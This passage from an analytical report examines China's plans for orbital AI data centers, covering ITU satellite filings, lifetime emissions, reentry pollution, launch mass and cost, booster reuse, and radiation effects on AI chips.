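The best counterargument is that Chinese planners are preparing for the 2030s. Orbital Chenguang expects to build its gigawatt data centers between 2031 and 2035. By then Chinese factories may be making many more chips, which could make electricity a bigger constraint. Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to use 17 percent of China's electricity by 2060. Forethought considers it credible that much of the world's new computing capacity could go to orbit during the 2030s, though it warns that chip production may be the bottleneck by then.

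This reply justifies research and test satellites now, but it doesn't show that orbit will be the better choice in 2035, because China's electricity supply on the ground will also have grown. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that renewables will generate 5,500 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about seven times the consultancy's highest estimate of what data centers will use that year.

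Yu Guobin's strategic reasons, to secure resources in space and give China a stronger voice there, are harder to test with energy figures. If a country waits until orbital computing is profitable, others may already have claimed the best radio frequencies and filled the most useful orbits. Besides SpaceX's million satellites and Starcloud's 88,000, the American rocket company Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 for data centers. China therefore has a reason to claim frequencies and orbits early, even if it never launches most of the satellites.

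### Permission to use orbit

Instead of a land permit and a grid connection, a satellite operator in China needs a launch license from the defense-industry agency (where some reports place Yu) and radio licenses from MIIT (Zhao Ce's ministry). Laser links need no radio license, but satellites still use radio for control and when clouds block the laser.

The government must also register the satellites' frequencies and orbits with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates them. An early filing gives its owner priority over later operators in negotiations about radio interference, but it doesn't reserve physical space in low Earth orbit.

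In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations. Two of them, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would have 96,714 satellites each. ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* reports that each would use 3,660 orbital planes. A new state research institute in Hebei, the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, filed for both. Hill notes in PolicyTracker's *Weekly Wrap* that the institute submitted the applications one day before it was registered. News reports of the filings don't connect either constellation with data centers.

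The ITU gives an operator seven years from filing to bring its first satellite into use. According to Hill, the operator must then deploy 10 percent of the constellation within two years, 50 percent within five and all of it within seven. The table applies those rules to CTC-1 and CTC-2 together.

| Latest date | Requirement | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | First satellite of each constellation in use | 2 |
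| End of 2034 | 10 percent | about 19,300 |
| End of 2037 | 50 percent | about 96,700 |
| End of 2039 | All | 193,428 |

Deploying all the satellites in the final seven years would mean launching about 27,600 a year. SpaceX, by far the busiest operator, launched 2,300 in 2025. China has only about 1,300 to 1,900 satellites in orbit, according to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026), which reports an even higher total for China's filings by June.

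Few observers expect China to launch all the satellites it has filed for. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the filing is too large to be a near-term deployment plan, and his title calls such filings "state weapons". Experts quoted in Cui (2026), in *我国新增超20万颗卫星申请*, describe them as routine paperwork, which operators normally start two to seven years before launch and often revise later. Both views could be right, since routine paperwork can also hold a place in the queue. Rwanda earlier filed for 337,320 satellites, and Hill reports that none has reached orbit.

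CGTN points out that operators who miss the deadlines risk losing their rights to spectrum and orbits. These resources are scarce too, and a Chinese company has to share them with foreign rivals, whereas a data center in Inner Mongolia doesn't need a foreign government to cooperate over its site.

### Is it "zero-carbon"?

Estimates of an orbital data center's lifetime emissions differ widely. In an October 2025 post on Nvidia's blog, Philip Johnston of Starcloud claimed tenfold carbon dioxide savings over the life of an orbital data center, compared with powering one on the ground. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) found that even under optimistic assumptions, computing in orbit caused up to ten times the emissions of the same work on the ground, mainly because of launch and re-entry. The paper used a tool that counts emissions from launch, operation and re-entry,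 and tested both a current rocket and a possible next-generation one.

Thales Alenia Space, which led the European ASCEND study, reported in 2024 that orbital data centers could cut emissions significantly, but only if they were launched on a rocket with a tenth of the lifetime emissions of existing rockets.

A rough calculation shows why the answers differ so much. According to Forethought, SpaceX's Starship uses 4,500 tonnes of oxygen and methane to launch a 150-tonne payload. Just under 1,000 tonnes of that is methane, and burning it produces about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 18 kilograms per kilogram of payload. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, burning the launch fuel emits about 720 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt.

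Emissions from building the satellite are much less certain, so the table tries three values. It leaves out the AI chips, which both kinds of data center need, and compares one kilowatt in orbit with three sources of electricity on the ground:

- **China's grid in 2030**, at 330 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. This follows from a high-end estimate in Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, which pairs 600 billion kilowatt-hours with 200 million tonnes of emissions.
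- **Off-grid solar with batteries**, at about 100 grams. This assumes 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries per kilowatt, each causing 80 kilograms of emissions and lasting 12 years.
- **Solar power with the grid as backup**, at 40 grams, a typical figure for making and installing the panels. It leaves out emissions from the backup power.

| Emissions from building each kg of satellite | Total per kilowatt, with launch fuel | Payback against the grid | Payback against solar with batteries | Payback against solar alone |
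|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 1,120 kg | 5 months | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50 kg | 2,720 kg | 11 months | 3.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 200 kg | 8,720 kg | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years |

If a satellite lasts five years, it causes fewer emissions than the same computing on China's average grid in all three cases. Compared with a data center in western China that runs mostly on local wind and solar power, it may never offset its own emissions. The second comparison is fairer for new data centers because the government is steering them toward that kind of power.

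The table's omissions and assumptions favor orbit. It leaves out soot and the emissions from making the rocket and its fuel, and it assumes a fully loaded Starship, which Chinese companies don't have. Rockets release soot high in the atmosphere, where it stays longer and warms the climate far more than soot near the ground. Kerosene rockets, which China uses widely, emit more soot than methane rockets.

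### Metals from burning satellites

When a satellite re-enters the atmosphere, much of its metal burns and leaves fine particles at high altitude. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) reports that about 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles sampled by aircraft in the stratosphere contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft.

Aluminum oxide worries researchers most because its surface can help chlorine destroy ozone. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations* (Ferreira et al., 2024) calculated that a typical 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide when it burns up on reentry. The paper estimated that reentering satellites produced about 17 tonnes in 2022 and that the large internet constellations then planned would produce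 over 360 tonnes a year.

A single gigawatt of orbital data centers could leave nearly three times as much aluminum oxide each year as the researchers expected from all those constellations. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the hardware would weigh 40,000 tonnes. If operators replaced it every five years and let the old satellites burn up, 8,000 tonnes would re-enter each year and leave about 960 tonnes of aluminum oxide, assuming the satellites contain the same share of aluminum as Ferreira's example. Nobody has measured how much ozone that would destroy. Designers could use less aluminum, though other materials may leave pollutants of their own.

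### Bright objects at dusk

Large orbital data centers would be easy to see from the ground. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) considers a five-gigawatt solar array about 4 kilometers on each side, orbiting at about 500 kilometers. It would look almost as wide as the Moon and outshine Venus. Dozens of them in a dawn-dusk orbit would form a chain from north to south, visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and again before sunrise.

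Marcy's estimate of the arrays' size is simple geometry, but the brightness estimate is much less certain. It is scaled up from Starlink satellites, whose 105 square meters of panels have about 140,000 times less area. Panels in a dawn-dusk orbit also face the Sun, so after sunset people on the ground would mostly see their unlit backs. Any visible light would have to come from beams, edges and other parts. An array 4 kilometers wide moving at over 7 kilometers a second would block a star overhead for only about half a second, not the seconds or even minutes Marcy expects.

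Orbital Chenguang's data centers would be smaller and orbit higher. Each would have 5.6 square kilometers of panels at an altitude of 750 kilometers. If the panels formed a square facing the observer, they would look about a third as wide as the Moon. SpaceX's 70-meter satellites would look like moving points of light to the naked eye, but the company has permission to launch up to a million of them, and long-exposure telescopes would record them as trails.

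## How much mass must be launched, and can Chinese rockets launch it?

A one-gigawatt orbital data center would weigh about 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes with current technology. China's rockets would need more than 70 years to launch that much at their 2025 pace. Orbital Chenguang's planned first constellation is only 200 kilowatts and would fit on about three rockets. Launching the full gigawatt would cost about $120 billion even at the target price for China's new reusable rockets. By early December 2026, no Chinese company had flown the same booster twice.

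### A mass budget for one gigawatt

Turyshev estimates the mass of each part of a satellite that supplies 100 kilowatts to its computers. For a gigawatt of computing, each kilogram per kilowatt adds 1,000 tonnes to the mass that must be launched. The table uses these estimates and adds the mass of batteries for eclipses.

| Part | Kilograms per kilowatt | Tonnes for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 17 | 17,000 |
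| Radiators | 12.5 | 12,500 |
| Server packaging, cold plates, coolant pipes and local wiring | 3–20 | 3,000–20,000 |
| Structure and unfolding parts | 2–7 | 2,000–7,000 |
| Propulsion and propellant | 0.8–5 | 800–5,000 |
| Radiation shielding | 0.2–4 | 200–4,000 |
| Steering, flight electronics and communications | 0.6–2.8 | 600–2,800 |
| Batteries for eclipses | 2–4 | 2,000–4,000 |
| Margin for parts that turn out heavier than planned | 0.7–10 | 700–10,000 |
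| Total | 39–82 | 39,000–82,000 |

The top of the range is unlikely because it assumes every part turns out heavy. In Turyshev's example, a cluster of 20 computing satellites and 4 satellites that handle traffic with the ground has a mass of about 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

His cost estimates assume 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is somewhat optimistic. Panels and radiators would take up most of that, leaving less than 11 kilograms per kilowatt for everything else. On the ground, an Nvidia rack of about 120 kilowatts weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, or 11 kilograms per kilowatt, so engineers would have to make the servers much lighter to reach 40.

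Solar panels are the heaviest item, and their mass varies most with the technology. Turyshev assumes arrays that produce 100 watts per kilogram, but the spacecraft arrays he cites range from 30 to 165. The panels would weigh about 10 kilograms per kilowatt at the high end of that range and 56 at the low end, which is more than his entire example satellite.

### Chenguang-1's ratio and Musk's target

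Chenguang-1, Orbital Chenguang's test satellite, weighs about 400 kilograms and has a maximum power of 6 kilowatts, according to Beijing Youth Daily. That is about 67 kilograms per kilowatt, or 67,000 tonnes for a gigawatt. Van Berkel quotes Elon Musk describing satellites with "100kW of compute power per ton", which would reduce the mass for a gigawatt to 10,000 tonnes.

Chenguang-1's ratio is a poor guide to a large system. Every satellite needs a flight computer, radios, direction sensors and a fitting that attaches it to the rocket. These weigh almost as much on a 6-kilowatt satellite as on one with several times the power. Chenguang-1 also carries a camera and experimental power and cooling equipment. A production satellite could drop the camera and use lighter versions of the rest.

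Making SpaceX's Starlink satellites larger reduced the mass needed per kilowatt, but only up to a point. By van Berkel's figures, the 300-kilogram first version needs 30 kilograms per kilowatt, the 800-kilogram V2 Mini needs 20, and the 2,000-kilogram V3 also needs 20.

Those figures assume that the panels produce 400 watts per square meter, which is high for Starlink. With 20 percent efficient cells and the 28 percent losses that Forethought estimates for such arrays, the V3 would produce about half as much power. Its ratio would be about 41, close to Turyshev's 40.

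The ratio of 67 kilograms per kilowatt is too low in one respect, because it is based on Chenguang-1's maximum power of six kilowatts, and some of that has to run the rest of the satellite. If the computers received four-fifths of it, as Turyshev's 25 percent overhead implies, the ratio would be 83 kilograms per kilowatt.

Musk's target looks out of reach with known hardware. The best arrays in Turyshev's range would use up all 10 kilograms. Forethought's lightest silicon panels would weigh about 8.4 kilograms, leaving 1.6 for the radiators, the servers and everything else. A satellite could meet the target only if its panels, radiators and servers all became several times lighter.

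### Thousands of launches

A rocket can carry less than its headline capacity to a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers. That orbit is higher than the one rocket makers usually quote, and because it passes near the poles, the rocket gets no help from Earth's eastward spin. China's Long March 12 can lift at least 12 tonnes to a low orbit, but *长十二火箭成功发射卫星互联网低轨29组卫星* (付, 2026) gives its capacity to a sun-synchronous orbit at 700 kilometers as only about 6 tonnes.

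Zhuque-3, a larger rocket from the private company LandSpace, can carry 18.3 tonnes, according to a column on Sina, a Chinese news portal. If that figure is for a low orbit, and Zhuque-3 loses the same share of its capacity as Long March 12 when flying to a dawn-dusk orbit, it could carry about 9 tonnes there. The table also lists Kinetica-1, the small rocket that launched Chenguang-1, with its average load so far, and SpaceX's Starship, with the 200 tonnes that van Berkel's figures imply.

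| Rocket | Load per launch | At 10 kg/kW (Musk) | At 40 kg/kW (Turyshev) | At 67 kg/kW (Chenguang-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetica-1 | 1.1 tonnes | 9,400 | 37,500 | 62,500 |
| Long March 12 | 6 tonnes | 1,700 | 6,700 | 11,100 |
| Zhuque-3 | about 9 tonnes | 1,100 | 4,400 | 7,400 |
| Starship, to a low orbit | 200 tonnes | 50 | 200 | 330 |

These numbers are minimums because they are based on every rocket carrying its maximum weight. Folded panels and radiators are bulky, so they may fill the nose cone before they reach the weight limit. Starship would also need more launches to reach the higher orbit.

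China made about 90 orbital launches in 2025. If each had carried a full Long March 12 load to a dawn-dusk orbit, they would have lifted 540 tonnes in total. That is probably an overestimate, since China has a few larger rockets but many smaller ones, and they do not always fly full. Even at that rate, launching a gigawatt would take about 19 years using Musk's ratio, 74 using Turyshev's and over 120 using Chenguang-1's.

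Kinetica-1's record is more typical of Chinese commercial rockets so far. It launched 110 satellites in 15 flights up to July 2026, Yicai reports. Their combined mass was just over 16 tonnes. Satellites with that total mass would provide about 240 kilowatts at Chenguang-1's ratio of power to mass.

Three Long March 12 rockets could launch Orbital Chenguang's 200-kilowatt first phase, which would weigh about 13 tonnes at the test satellite's mass-to-power ratio. The 16 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2031 to 2035 would require 640,000 tonnes of hardware at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Launching it all in those five years would take 58 Long March 12 flights a day.

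Launches would also have to continue after the data center was complete. Replacing a fifth of the satellites each year would take over 1,300 Long March 12 flights, nearly 15 times as many launches as China made in 2025.

Even SpaceX's Falcon 9 fleet, carrying nothing else, would need 13 to 17 years at its 2025 launch rate to lift a gigawatt of orbital data centers at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel gives a rate of 12 to 16 Falcon 9 launches a month in 2025, each able to carry at least 20 Starlink V2 Minis, or 16 tonnes. That comes to 2,300 to 3,100 tonnes a year.

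### Guowang and Thousand Sails

Two internet constellations are already competing for China's rockets. Guowang, a state project, is planned to have about 13,000 satellites, and Thousand Sails (Qianfan), which Shanghai backs, about 15,000. The Long March 12 that flew on November 9, 2026 carried satellites for Guowang. Six days earlier, a new rocket, Kinetica-2, had made its second flight, carrying a batch for Thousand Sails, according to Xinhua.

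If each satellite weighs 300 kilograms, the two constellations would weigh about 8,400 tonnes in total. Launching them would take more than 15 years at the generous rate of 540 tonnes a year, not counting replacement satellites or data centers.

Zhang Xiaodong says China needs 500 rockets a year for its planned satellites. If each carried 6 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit, together they could lift 3,000 tonnes a year. Even if all of them were used for orbital data centers, launching a gigawatt of computing would take 13 years.

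New rockets won't immediately free up capacity for data centers either. Scientific American describes Long March 10B, the first Chinese rocket to have its booster recovered, as crucial for China's plans to deploy internet constellations. The constellations' operators also have deadlines for using their radio frequencies, which gives them a reason to pay for early launches.

In the longer run, though, the constellations could help orbital data centers by giving rocket companies a reason to build larger factories and fly more often, which should lower launch prices. Investors seem to expect this. Private Chinese space companies raised 17.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026), an article on an investor blog.

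### Two recovered boosters and no reflights

A rocket's booster, or first stage, does most of the early work and normally falls back to Earth as scrap. China had never recovered one from an orbital launch before 2026. In December 2025, Zhuque-3 reached orbit on its first flight, but its booster crashed after "abnormal combustion", according to Astronomy's *China catches its first reusable booster*. A Long March 12A booster crashed the same month. These were the main rockets' records by early December 2026:

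- Long March 10B succeeded on July 10. Its booster came down over a sea platform and hooked onto a net of steel cables, China's first recovery of an orbital booster, as Connor (2026) reports in *China retrieves booster in reusable rocket breakthrough*.
- Zhuque-3 succeeded on its second flight, on August 19. Its booster landed upright on legs in the northwestern province of Gansu, according to Spaceflight Now's *LandSpace becomes first commercial Chinese company to land an orbital-class booster* (2026).
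- Long March 12A has no recovered booster. On its first flight, one of three engines failed to relight for the final burn, and the booster hit the ground about five kilometers from its target. A second flight was due no earlier than November 3.
- Long March 12B reached orbit on its first flight, on June 1, with satellites for Thousand Sails on board. It made no attempt to land its booster, Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026) reports.
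- Tianlong-3, from the private company Space Pioneer, had flown or attempted an orbital flight by June 1, according to New Space Economy, but has no recovered booster.
- Kinetica-2 succeeded on November 3, also without a booster recovery.

Recovering a booster saves money only if it can fly again cheaply. Nexithon Technologies reports that neither recovered booster had flown again by December 6. The Zhuque-3 booster came back with at least one damaged leg, and the ground crew toppled it because it might have fallen on its own. Toppling it damaged the tanks but protected the engines.

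LandSpace then took all nine engines apart for inspection. It replaced some clamps and fasteners and test-fired each engine at several levels of thrust, according to Science and Technology Daily. The results matched the preflight data closely enough for the company to declare the engines fit for reuse. *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* (Chu, 2026) calls this a step toward China's first reflight.

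Passing that test is progress, but it came three months after the landing. To fly boosters often, LandSpace will have to learn which inspections it can safely skip, and it says it wants to reduce unnecessary disassembly and repeat testing. SpaceX has far more experience, with nearly 700 Falcon 9 flights by July 2026.

The schedule may also be slipping. After the July recovery, *the PRC achieves its first rocket first-stage recovery* predicted a reuse flight within months and reported plans for at least four more commercial recovery attempts in late 2026. By December 6, Zhuque-3 was the only Chinese commercial rocket with a recovered booster.

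### The launch bill

Zhang Yushuo reports in *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?* that Falcon 9 launches cost about $3,000 per kilogram. The near-term target for China's next reusable rockets is about the same, at 20,000 yuan ($2,960). Since that is a target, Chinese customers probably pay more today. Forethought's estimate for current launches is lower, at $1,500 per kilogram.

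Proponents of orbital computing want much lower launch prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch might stop being the main obstacle. Zhou Qiushi, a cofounder of the Shanghai company Dongfang Tiansuan, puts the "critical point" at 2,000 yuan (about $300) per kilogram. He argues in a September 2026 video from Science and Technology Daily that at that price, computing capacity in space would cost as little as on the ground.

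The table gives the cost of launching one gigawatt, without the cost of building anything.

| Launch price per kilogram | 10,000 tonnes (Musk) | 40,000 tonnes (Turyshev) | 67,000 tonnes (Chenguang-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000: Falcon 9, and the Chinese target | $30 billion | $120 billion | $200 billion |
| $1,500: Forethought's current price | $15 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| $300: Zhou's threshold | $3 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |
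| $200: Google's threshold | $2 billion | $8 billion | $13 billion |

Van Berkel puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center on Earth at $35 billion to $60 billion, including chips. With Turyshev's ratio and a launch price of $3,000 per kilogram, launch alone would cost at least twice as much as building the data center on Earth. At $200 per kilogram, launch would use up nearly all of Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion in credit lines.

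### Where the thresholds come from

Google's threshold is based on a comparison of launch and electricity costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like the Starlink V2 costs about $810 per kilowatt for each year it operates. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt each year for electricity, so the two costs are roughly comparable. For satellites with more mass per kilowatt, the estimated launch cost rises to as much as $7,500.

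If the satellite lasts five years, a cost of $810 per kilowatt per year implies a mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At Turyshev's figure of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch price would have to fall to $100 per kilogram to keep the yearly cost the same.

Orbital data centers compare less favorably in China, where electricity is cheaper. At 0.19 to 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, supplying one kilowatt continuously costs roughly $240 to $550 a year. To match that, launch would have to cost about $60 to $140 per kilogram with Google's implied mass, or $30 to $70 with Turyshev's. Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram is therefore too high for a Chinese company that could build in Inner Mongolia instead.

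Zhou's threshold also depends on the mass per kilowatt. At 2,000 yuan per kilogram, launching a kilowatt costs about $3,000 at Musk's ratio and $20,000 at Chenguang-1's. Turyshev estimates that power, cooling and buildings on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, matching the ground cost would allow $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for building and launching the satellite. Zhou's launch price alone would exceed the lower limit.

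Chinese companies currently spend more on building a satellite than on launching it. Xue Xiaobu, who chairs a satellite maker in Qingdao, said at a roundtable that a traditional communications satellite of about one tonne costs 200 million to 300 million yuan to build, Zhang Yushuo reports. That is 200,000 to 300,000 yuan per kilogram, at least ten times the launch price Chinese companies are aiming for. Xue expects mass production to cut the cost to tens of millions of yuan per satellite and eventually to below ten million.

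### Getting to $200

Reusing boosters would not be enough to reach either threshold. Xia Dongkun of the rocket company Galactic Energy estimates that the first stage accounts for about 70 percent of a rocket's launch cost, according to Nexithon Technologies. If LandSpace flew each Zhuque-3 booster 20 times, its reported goal, and spent nothing on repairs, each launch would still cost about a third as much as one with a new booster, because the other 30 percent of the cost would remain.

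The target of 20,000 yuan per kilogram is already for reusable rockets, so a further tenfold drop to 2,000 yuan would have to come from much larger rockets, reusable upper stages or cheaper manufacturing. China is developing a much larger rocket, Long March 9, but it hasn't flown yet.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their forecast on SpaceX's past prices, which fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass the company had launched doubled. If this trend continued, the price could drop below $200 by about 2035, but SpaceX would need to launch Starship around 180 times a year. With 70 percent fewer launches, the price would be about $300.

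If Chinese launch prices follow the same rule, falling 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass launched, a tenfold price cut would take just over ten doublings, or more than a thousandfold growth in total mass. A new type of rocket can lower prices faster than that, as Falcon 9 did, but a few booster landings are not evidence that China has such a rocket.

SpaceX designed both stages of Starship to be reusable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the company's own costs could fall to $60 per kilogram if each part flew ten times, though customers might still pay up to $250 per kilogram because of its profit margins. Chinese developers are unlikely to get access to Starship.

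SpaceX has not yet shown that it can operate Starship for $200 per kilogram, which van Berkel's 2026 paper treats as an expected price. In Starship's first 11 test flights, through October 2025, the company caught and reflew boosters but put no working satellites into orbit. In August 2026 it was still launching Starlink satellites on Falcon 9, Spaceflight Now reported.

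## Can AI hardware survive radiation and go without repair?

Commercial AI chips can probably survive five years of radiation at 700 to 800 kilometers if they sit behind about a centimeter of aluminum. Going without repair is harder. At the failure rates of data centers on the ground, about 620 to 860 of every 1,000 processors would still work after five years. The Beijing plan depends on assembling data centers in orbit in the 2030s, but China has so far tested only parts of that work.

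### Where the radiation comes from

Total ionizing dose builds up slowly. Particles passing through a chip leave electric charge in its insulating layers, and over the years the charge makes transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the dose in rads, each equal to a hundredth of a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram.

A single-event effect happens immediately when one particle leaves a dense trail of charge in a chip. It can flip bits, crash processors, or cause a short circuit called a latchup, which may burn out the chip unless the satellite quickly cuts the power.

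At 700 to 800 kilometers, most of the dose behind thick shielding comes from protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field. These protons form a belt that lies mostly higher up but dips toward the ground over Brazil and the South Atlantic because the magnetic field is off-center. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit crosses this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, several times a day. About 29 times a day, it also passes near a pole, where the magnetic field gives little protection from solar storms or cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. Cosmic rays add little to the total dose, but the heaviest ones leave the most charge in a single hit.

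Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate a dose of about 150 rad a year for their orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. The dose is much higher behind thinner shielding. Turyshev gives order-of-magnitude figures of about 5,000 rad over five years at 600 kilometers, behind 3.5 millimeters, and 12,000 to 20,000 rad at 1,200 kilometers. Interpolating between these two altitudes gives roughly 1,200 to 1,800 rad a year at 750 kilometers. Behind 10 millimeters, a cautious estimate for 750 kilometers would be 300 rad a year, double Google's estimate for its lower orbit.

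Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. Turyshev's mass budget allows up to 4 kilograms of shielding per kilowatt, so a 100-kilowatt satellite could carry about 15 square meters of it. That is enough for a compact block of servers but not for the thin panels that Gaalema and colleagues propose. Shielding one whole face of those panels would add 78 kilograms per kilowatt, nearly twice the mass per kilowatt of Turyshev's entire satellite, so their design would have to limit shielding to a small patch around each chip.

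### What one flipped bit can do

An AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Suppose one of them is 0.5, stored in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent that sets the number's size, and the rest hold its digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes 0.5 to 0.50000006, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to swamp every calculation that uses it.

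*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports simulations of such faults in the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Flips of the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output in 23 to 24 percent of cases, 26 to 96 times the rate for low-order bits. Sign flips often did no harm because later steps in the model rescale or cut off the values.

Many other flips are harmless too. The bit may belong to a weight that hardly matters for the current request, or the memory may correct it. A harmful flip in a calculation affects one answer, while one in a stored weight can affect every answer until the satellite reloads the model from a clean copy. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes an added weakness in language models. They write each word based on the previous ones, so an early error can grow into drifting or incoherent text.

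Bit flips can make a model collapse completely, but they rarely do. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 simulated trials that each flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model, far more than protected memory should suffer in orbit. Most of the damaged models still predicted text almost normally, but 26 broke down. The researchers traced some of these breakdowns to single bits that could cause a collapse alone.

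Ordinary error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a stored word but not two. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that two flips in the same weight did only slightly more damage than one. A small model averaged 64.0 across 13 benchmarks after one flip and 61.9 after two.

These results all come from software that flips bits on purpose. But *Thinking Inside the Box* reports tests that exposed Google's AI chips to beams of neutrons, protons and heavy ions, equivalent to more than 1,000 years in space. In those tests, one fault tended to corrupt a rectangular block of results, so simulations of single flipped bits may underestimate the harm.

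The parts around the processor also matter. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes tests of a small commercial chip running an image-recognition model. All nine faults began while a wide beam was hitting the chip, its memory and other circuits on the board, and none began under a narrow beam centered on the chip. The paper also describes a fault during which the program stayed alive and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal.

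### Google's chip in the proton beam

The Suncatcher paper contains the first published radiation test of this kind of high-performance AI chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI processors, in a 67-megaelectronvolt proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and also tested its host server. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the high-bandwidth memory beside it. The beam came from below, so the team could leave the main heat sink in place and run the chip at full power. The chip ran memory tests, heavy calculations and a complete transformer, the type of model behind chatbots.

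At the strongest setting, the chip absorbed 1,000 rad a minute, or five years of the expected orbital dose in 45 seconds.

The memory was the first part to behave irregularly, after 2,000 rad, about 2.7 times the 750 rad that Google expects over a five-year mission. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried and 20 times the expected dose.

The memory's margin is smaller in Orbital Chenguang's orbit, where it falls to 1.3 at 300 rad a year. Behind only a few millimeters of aluminum, the memory would reach 2,000 rad in 13 to 20 months, so a data center at that altitude needs the thicker shielding.

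The test was limited because only one chip received the full 15,000 rad and protons cannot fully reproduce the effects of the heaviest cosmic rays. Chinese AI chips also come from different factories and may use different memory, so Orbital Chenguang would have to test its own chips.

Single-event effects were more frequent. The table converts Google's results to rates for a year in orbit with a dose of 150 rad. At 300 rad, the rates would double.

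| Fault | Average dose per fault | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | 17 rad | 9 a year | 10 an hour |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 a year | 4 an hour |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rad | 1 in 33 years | nearly 1 a day |

These rates look tolerable for answering users' questions. A chip that handles one request a second would silently give a wrong result about once in 3 million requests, far less often than chatbots make mistakes for other reasons. The host server would crash about once every 17 months and could restart.

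Training is more fragile because thousands of chips work on one job, and an error on one of them can spread to the rest. Turyshev gives a formula for the share of working time a job loses:

share lost = s/i + r × (t + i/2)

Here s is the time it takes to save the job's progress, i is the interval between saves, r is the rate of faults and t is the time to recover from one. If the job runs on 10,000 chips, saving takes 10 seconds and recovery takes a minute, it would lose about 21 percent of its time to uncorrectable memory errors alone, even with the best interval of a little over two minutes. The silent errors would add to this loss, and the job would have to detect them before it could undo them.

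Forethought is less concerned about training, partly because it expects only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU per year. Google's result implies at least 34 times as many. The chips and methods differ, but Google's rate deserves more weight because it is based on 203 errors counted in a beam test. Google's team considers the effect on training an open question.

### Hardened chips and protected commercial chips

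Radiation-hardened chips use special circuits and manufacturing to resist damage. According to van Berkel, they are expensive, slower and several generations behind commercial chips, which rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. Xinhua reports that China's industry ministry nevertheless plans to support development of radiation-resistant chips for space.

The usual alternative is to protect a commercial chip in several ways at once.

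| Protection | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm of aluminum | Accumulated dose | 27 kg per square meter |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits in memory | About 12.5 percent more memory; tens of percent for stronger codes |
| Repeating each calculation and comparing | Silent wrong results | Twice the computing |
| Running three copies and taking a vote | Silent wrong results, without a rerun | Three times the computing |
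| Software limits on values | Huge numbers from flipped exponent bits | Little computing, but small errors get through |
| Saving progress and restarting | Crashes and detected errors | Storage and repeated work |

Running every computation three times would make an orbital data center far too heavy, because each kilowatt of useful computing would need 120 kilograms of satellite instead of 40. Software limits need much less extra hardware. If a layer's values normally stay between −10 and 10, a program can cut off anything outside that range, which turns a catastrophic error into a small one. Wen Yonggang's team in Singapore combines such limits with changes to the path a request takes through the model and to the layout of its memory. Yicai notes that the results so far come mainly from simulations.

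*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using hardened parts for the functions that must not fail and commercial chips, with checks around them, for the heavy computing. Accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, fit this approach. Van Berkel writes that Starlink uses hardened versions of two chips, while *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, says Starlink has shown at scale that expensive hardened processors are unnecessary. Both accounts can be true, because a satellite can have a few hardened control chips and still do most of its work on ordinary ones.

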